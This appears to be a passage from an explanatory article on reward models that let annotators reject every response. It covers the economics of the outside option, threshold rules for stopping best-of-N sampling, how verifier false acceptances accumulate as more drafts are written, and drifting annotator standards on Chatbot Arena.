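|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
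| Both invented | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |

People's choices between two correct drafts look the same as their choices between two invented ones, so these choices don't train a reward model to score the two kinds of draft differently. If people also compared correct drafts with invented ones, the model could learn how far apart the two kinds are, but not where between them a draft becomes acceptable.

Researchers sometimes fix the constant by convention. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) requires the rewards to average zero over a reference set of prompts and responses. A reward of zero then means that a response is average for that set, and the average could be good or bad.

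### The option to buy nothing

Economists who study demand have a similar problem. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, modeled American car buyers who choose whichever option gives them the highest utility, including an "outside alternative" of buying none of the cars and spending the money on other things. If every car became less attractive by the same amount, a simple model without the outside alternative would predict no change in people's choices, while a model that includes it would predict that fewer people buy a car.

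Only differences in utility affect choices, so Berry and colleagues subtract the utility of buying nothing from that of each car. Buying nothing then has a utility of zero, and any car with a positive utility is better than no car.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to reward models. Their annotators may choose one of the J responses to a prompt or reject them all. The reward R_i is the appeal of response i minus the appeal of rejecting everything, and the probabilities are

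P(choose i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

The 1 is exp(0), so rejection works like the null option with a fixed logit of 0 in the image example. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

R_i = log(P(choose i) / P(reject all))

The reward is therefore the log-odds of choosing the response over rejection. For the kettle drafts, the probabilities are:

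| Pair | Choose better draft | Choose worse draft | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Both invented | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

People choose one of the two drafts with probability 0.96 for the correct pair and 0.29 for the invented pair. When they do choose one, they pick the better draft with probability 0.88, so the overall probability of picking it is 0.84 for the correct pair and 0.26 for the invented pair. Adding a constant to both rewards would now change how often people reject the pair, so their choices determine where zero is on the reward scale.

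Rho and Lee count a response as acceptable if its reward is above zero. This is a lenient standard. At a reward of 0.2, for example, 45% of annotators who saw only that response would reject it.

Annotators are sometimes already allowed to reject both responses. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses and let them answer "Neither response is valid". They then removed every pair that received even one such answer. This is reasonable for a model that only has to rank responses, but it removes the evidence needed to set a zero point.

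Changing the share of rejections in the training data also moves the zero point. Suppose annotators reject 20% of pairs, and a developer resamples the data so that half are rejections. The odds of choosing a response over rejection fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which lowers every reward by log 4, or about 1.39. Many acceptable responses would then have negative rewards.

### Stopping when a draft is good enough

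Rho and Lee use the new rewards to decide when to stop writing drafts. With a budget of 32 drafts in two batches, the procedure is:

1. Write 16 drafts and compare the highest reward with a threshold.
2. If it is above the threshold, return that draft and stop.
3. Otherwise, write 16 more and compare the highest of all 32 rewards with a second threshold.
4. If it still falls short, decline to answer or return the best draft anyway.

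A fast version sets both thresholds to 0. A cautious version raises the threshold as the number of drafts grows, because the highest reward is then more likely to be high by chance.

To set the cautious thresholds, Rho and Lee generate 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and use a statistical test to find "hard" prompts, for which fewer than 5% of responses seem acceptable. With their settings, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses has a reward above 0. If F(r) is the share of rewards on hard prompts that are at or below r, the threshold τ_N for N drafts solves

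F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

For example, if 99.5% of these rewards are at or below 0, the threshold for 32 drafts is the reward that only about 0.016% of single drafts exceed. The best of 32 then has a 0.5% chance of passing, the same as a single draft with a threshold of 0. In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.599 for 16 drafts and 0.748 for 32.

This method's weakness is that it relies on the reward model to identify hard prompts. If every response to a prompt is bad but 5% get positive rewards by mistake, about 7 or 8 of the 150 will look acceptable. The prompt will not count as hard, so these mistakes will not raise the threshold.

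### The film review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method without human annotators. A small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, continued the openings of film reviews. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation from −1 to 1, and a positive score counted as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice, they added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of 0, which stood for rejecting both, then recorded whichever was highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

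The simulated annotator was so noisy that, even if both continuations had the worst possible score, it would reject them only 1/(1 + 2 × exp(−1)) = 58% of the time. The reward model had to learn the zero point from these inconsistent choices. But the noise was independent from one choice to the next, whereas real annotators may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as accepting a made-up claim that is stated confidently.

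The table shows the results for a budget of 32 drafts. The counts add up to 2,000, although the paper mentions only 1,000 test prompts.

| Rule | Acceptable, returned | Unacceptable, returned | Acceptable, withheld | Unacceptable, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the best of 32 | 1,613 | 387 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |
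| Two batches, rising thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |

Rho and Lee report that rising thresholds reduce false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. Their baseline (second row), which they call standard best-of-N, already uses the outside option, whereas ordinary best-of-N never withholds a draft. Always answering would return 387 unacceptable drafts (first row, derived from the second).

This caution reduced the share of acceptable drafts that the system returned from 95.4% to 65.7%, and most of the drafts it withheld were acceptable. Suppose, as in Chow's rule, that returning an unacceptable draft carries a penalty of 1 and withholding any draft carries a penalty of c. A threshold of 0 is better than always answering if c is below 177/251, or about 0.71. Moving from there to rising thresholds withholds 633 more drafts to avoid 147 false acceptances, so it is better only if c is below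 about 0.23. A shop that can easily pass questions to its staff might accept that tradeoff, but many other users would do better with a threshold of 0.

The fast version in the third row reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with 15 more false acceptances than the baseline. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared, so it remains unclear how well the method works with human annotators or on questions of fact.

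### How false acceptances accumulate

With a threshold of 0, false acceptances in the experiment rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32, even though the average true score also rose. More drafts usually give the reward model a better one to choose, but when every draft is bad, they only increase the chance that it accepts a bad one.

Suppose all N drafts are bad and each has a 5% chance of passing the threshold by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

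1 − 0.95^N

This is 5% for one draft, 34% for 8 and 81% for 32. Keeping the total at 5% with 32 drafts would require a rate of about 0.16% per draft.

The growth is slower if some prompts fool the reward model more than others. All three patterns below have an average rate of 5% for a single draft:

| Bad drafts | Every prompt has a 5% rate | Half have a 10% rate, half 0% | 5% have a 100% rate, the rest 0% |
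|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 28% | 5% |
| 32 | 81% | 48% | 5% |

Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Some wrong answers evidently convince almost any judge, so drafts that repeat one of them will tend to pass or fail together. This also limits the benefit of adding judges. A majority vote among more judges makes accepted answers more reliable only if it increases the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. It did so on GPQA, a set of science questions, but not on MATH-500.

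Iyengar also gives a formula for cases where some drafts may be right. Let p be the chance that a draft is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right draft, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each draft is then both right and accepted with probability a = t × p, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f × (1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted draft, then

P(returns a right draft) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

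For a hard prompt with p = 0.02, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results are:

| Drafts | Returns a right draft | Returns a wrong draft | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 93.3% |
| 8 | 11.4% | 31.1% | 57.4% |
| 32 | 23.9% | 65.2% | 10.9% |

Writing more drafts lets the system answer questions it would otherwise have refused, but only 27% of those answers are right, no matter how many drafts it writes. Returning the highest-scoring draft instead can do better or worse, depending on whether the drafts with the very highest scores tend to be right.

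The same accumulation can contaminate training data. Developers sometimes sample many solutions to a hard problem and train on those that pass a verifier. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a larger sample makes it more likely that a wrong solution passes and enters the training set.

Tests of best-of-N can leave out cases where every answer is wrong. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) evaluated 14 scoring methods, one of them based on length alone, on five benchmarks with 32 answers to each question. In 30 of the 70 combinations of method and benchmark, choosing the highest-scoring answer did worse than always taking the answer in the same position, such as the seventh, with the position picked in hindsight. The data included only questions with at least one right answer among the 32, so the test could not show what happens when all of them are wrong.

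### Whose standard of acceptability

A single reward can also hide disagreement among annotators. A draft gets a reward of about 0 both when every annotator is undecided about it and when half would accept it and half reject it. Berry and colleagues let the value of buying nothing vary between consumers, since some have better public transport or already own a used car. Rho and Lee let the standard vary between prompts, but not between annotators.

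The standard can also change over time. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters over time, and controlling for prompt type made little difference. Among votes for one of the two answers, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

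In 14 pairs with many votes both early and late in the period, the share of rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In the outside-option model, this is equivalent to lowering every reward by

log(0.845/0.155) − log(0.767/0.233) = 0.50

The reward of an unchanged draft would therefore have fallen from 0.3 to −0.2, while a Bradley–Terry model would have been unaffected. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by subtracting the trend in other unchanged pairs, which cut the average rise for individual models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could similarly ask annotators to judge a fixed set of responses at regular intervals. Whether to correct for the drift depends on the purpose, since users who have become harder to please may need better answers.

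Drafts from the same model are often similar, which can also make the outside-option model's predictions wrong. The outside-option model assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If annotators would accept a draft 5% of the time on its own, it predicts that they will accept one of 8 equally bad drafts 30% of the time, and one of 32 drafts 63% of the time. That is implausible if the drafts are nearly identical, because someone who rejects one will probably reject them all. *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand* (Bajari and Benkard, 2003) describes a related problem in economics, where adding products to such a model means that fewer people buy nothing, unless the products' average utility keeps falling.

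*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the assumption also fails for related models on Chatbot Arena. Votes between two versions of a model were more one-sided than the versions' results against other models implied, as if the gap between their scores were 1.37 times as large. Rho and Lee think the assumption is a tolerable approximation for their experiment, but acknowledge that closely related responses would need a more complex model.
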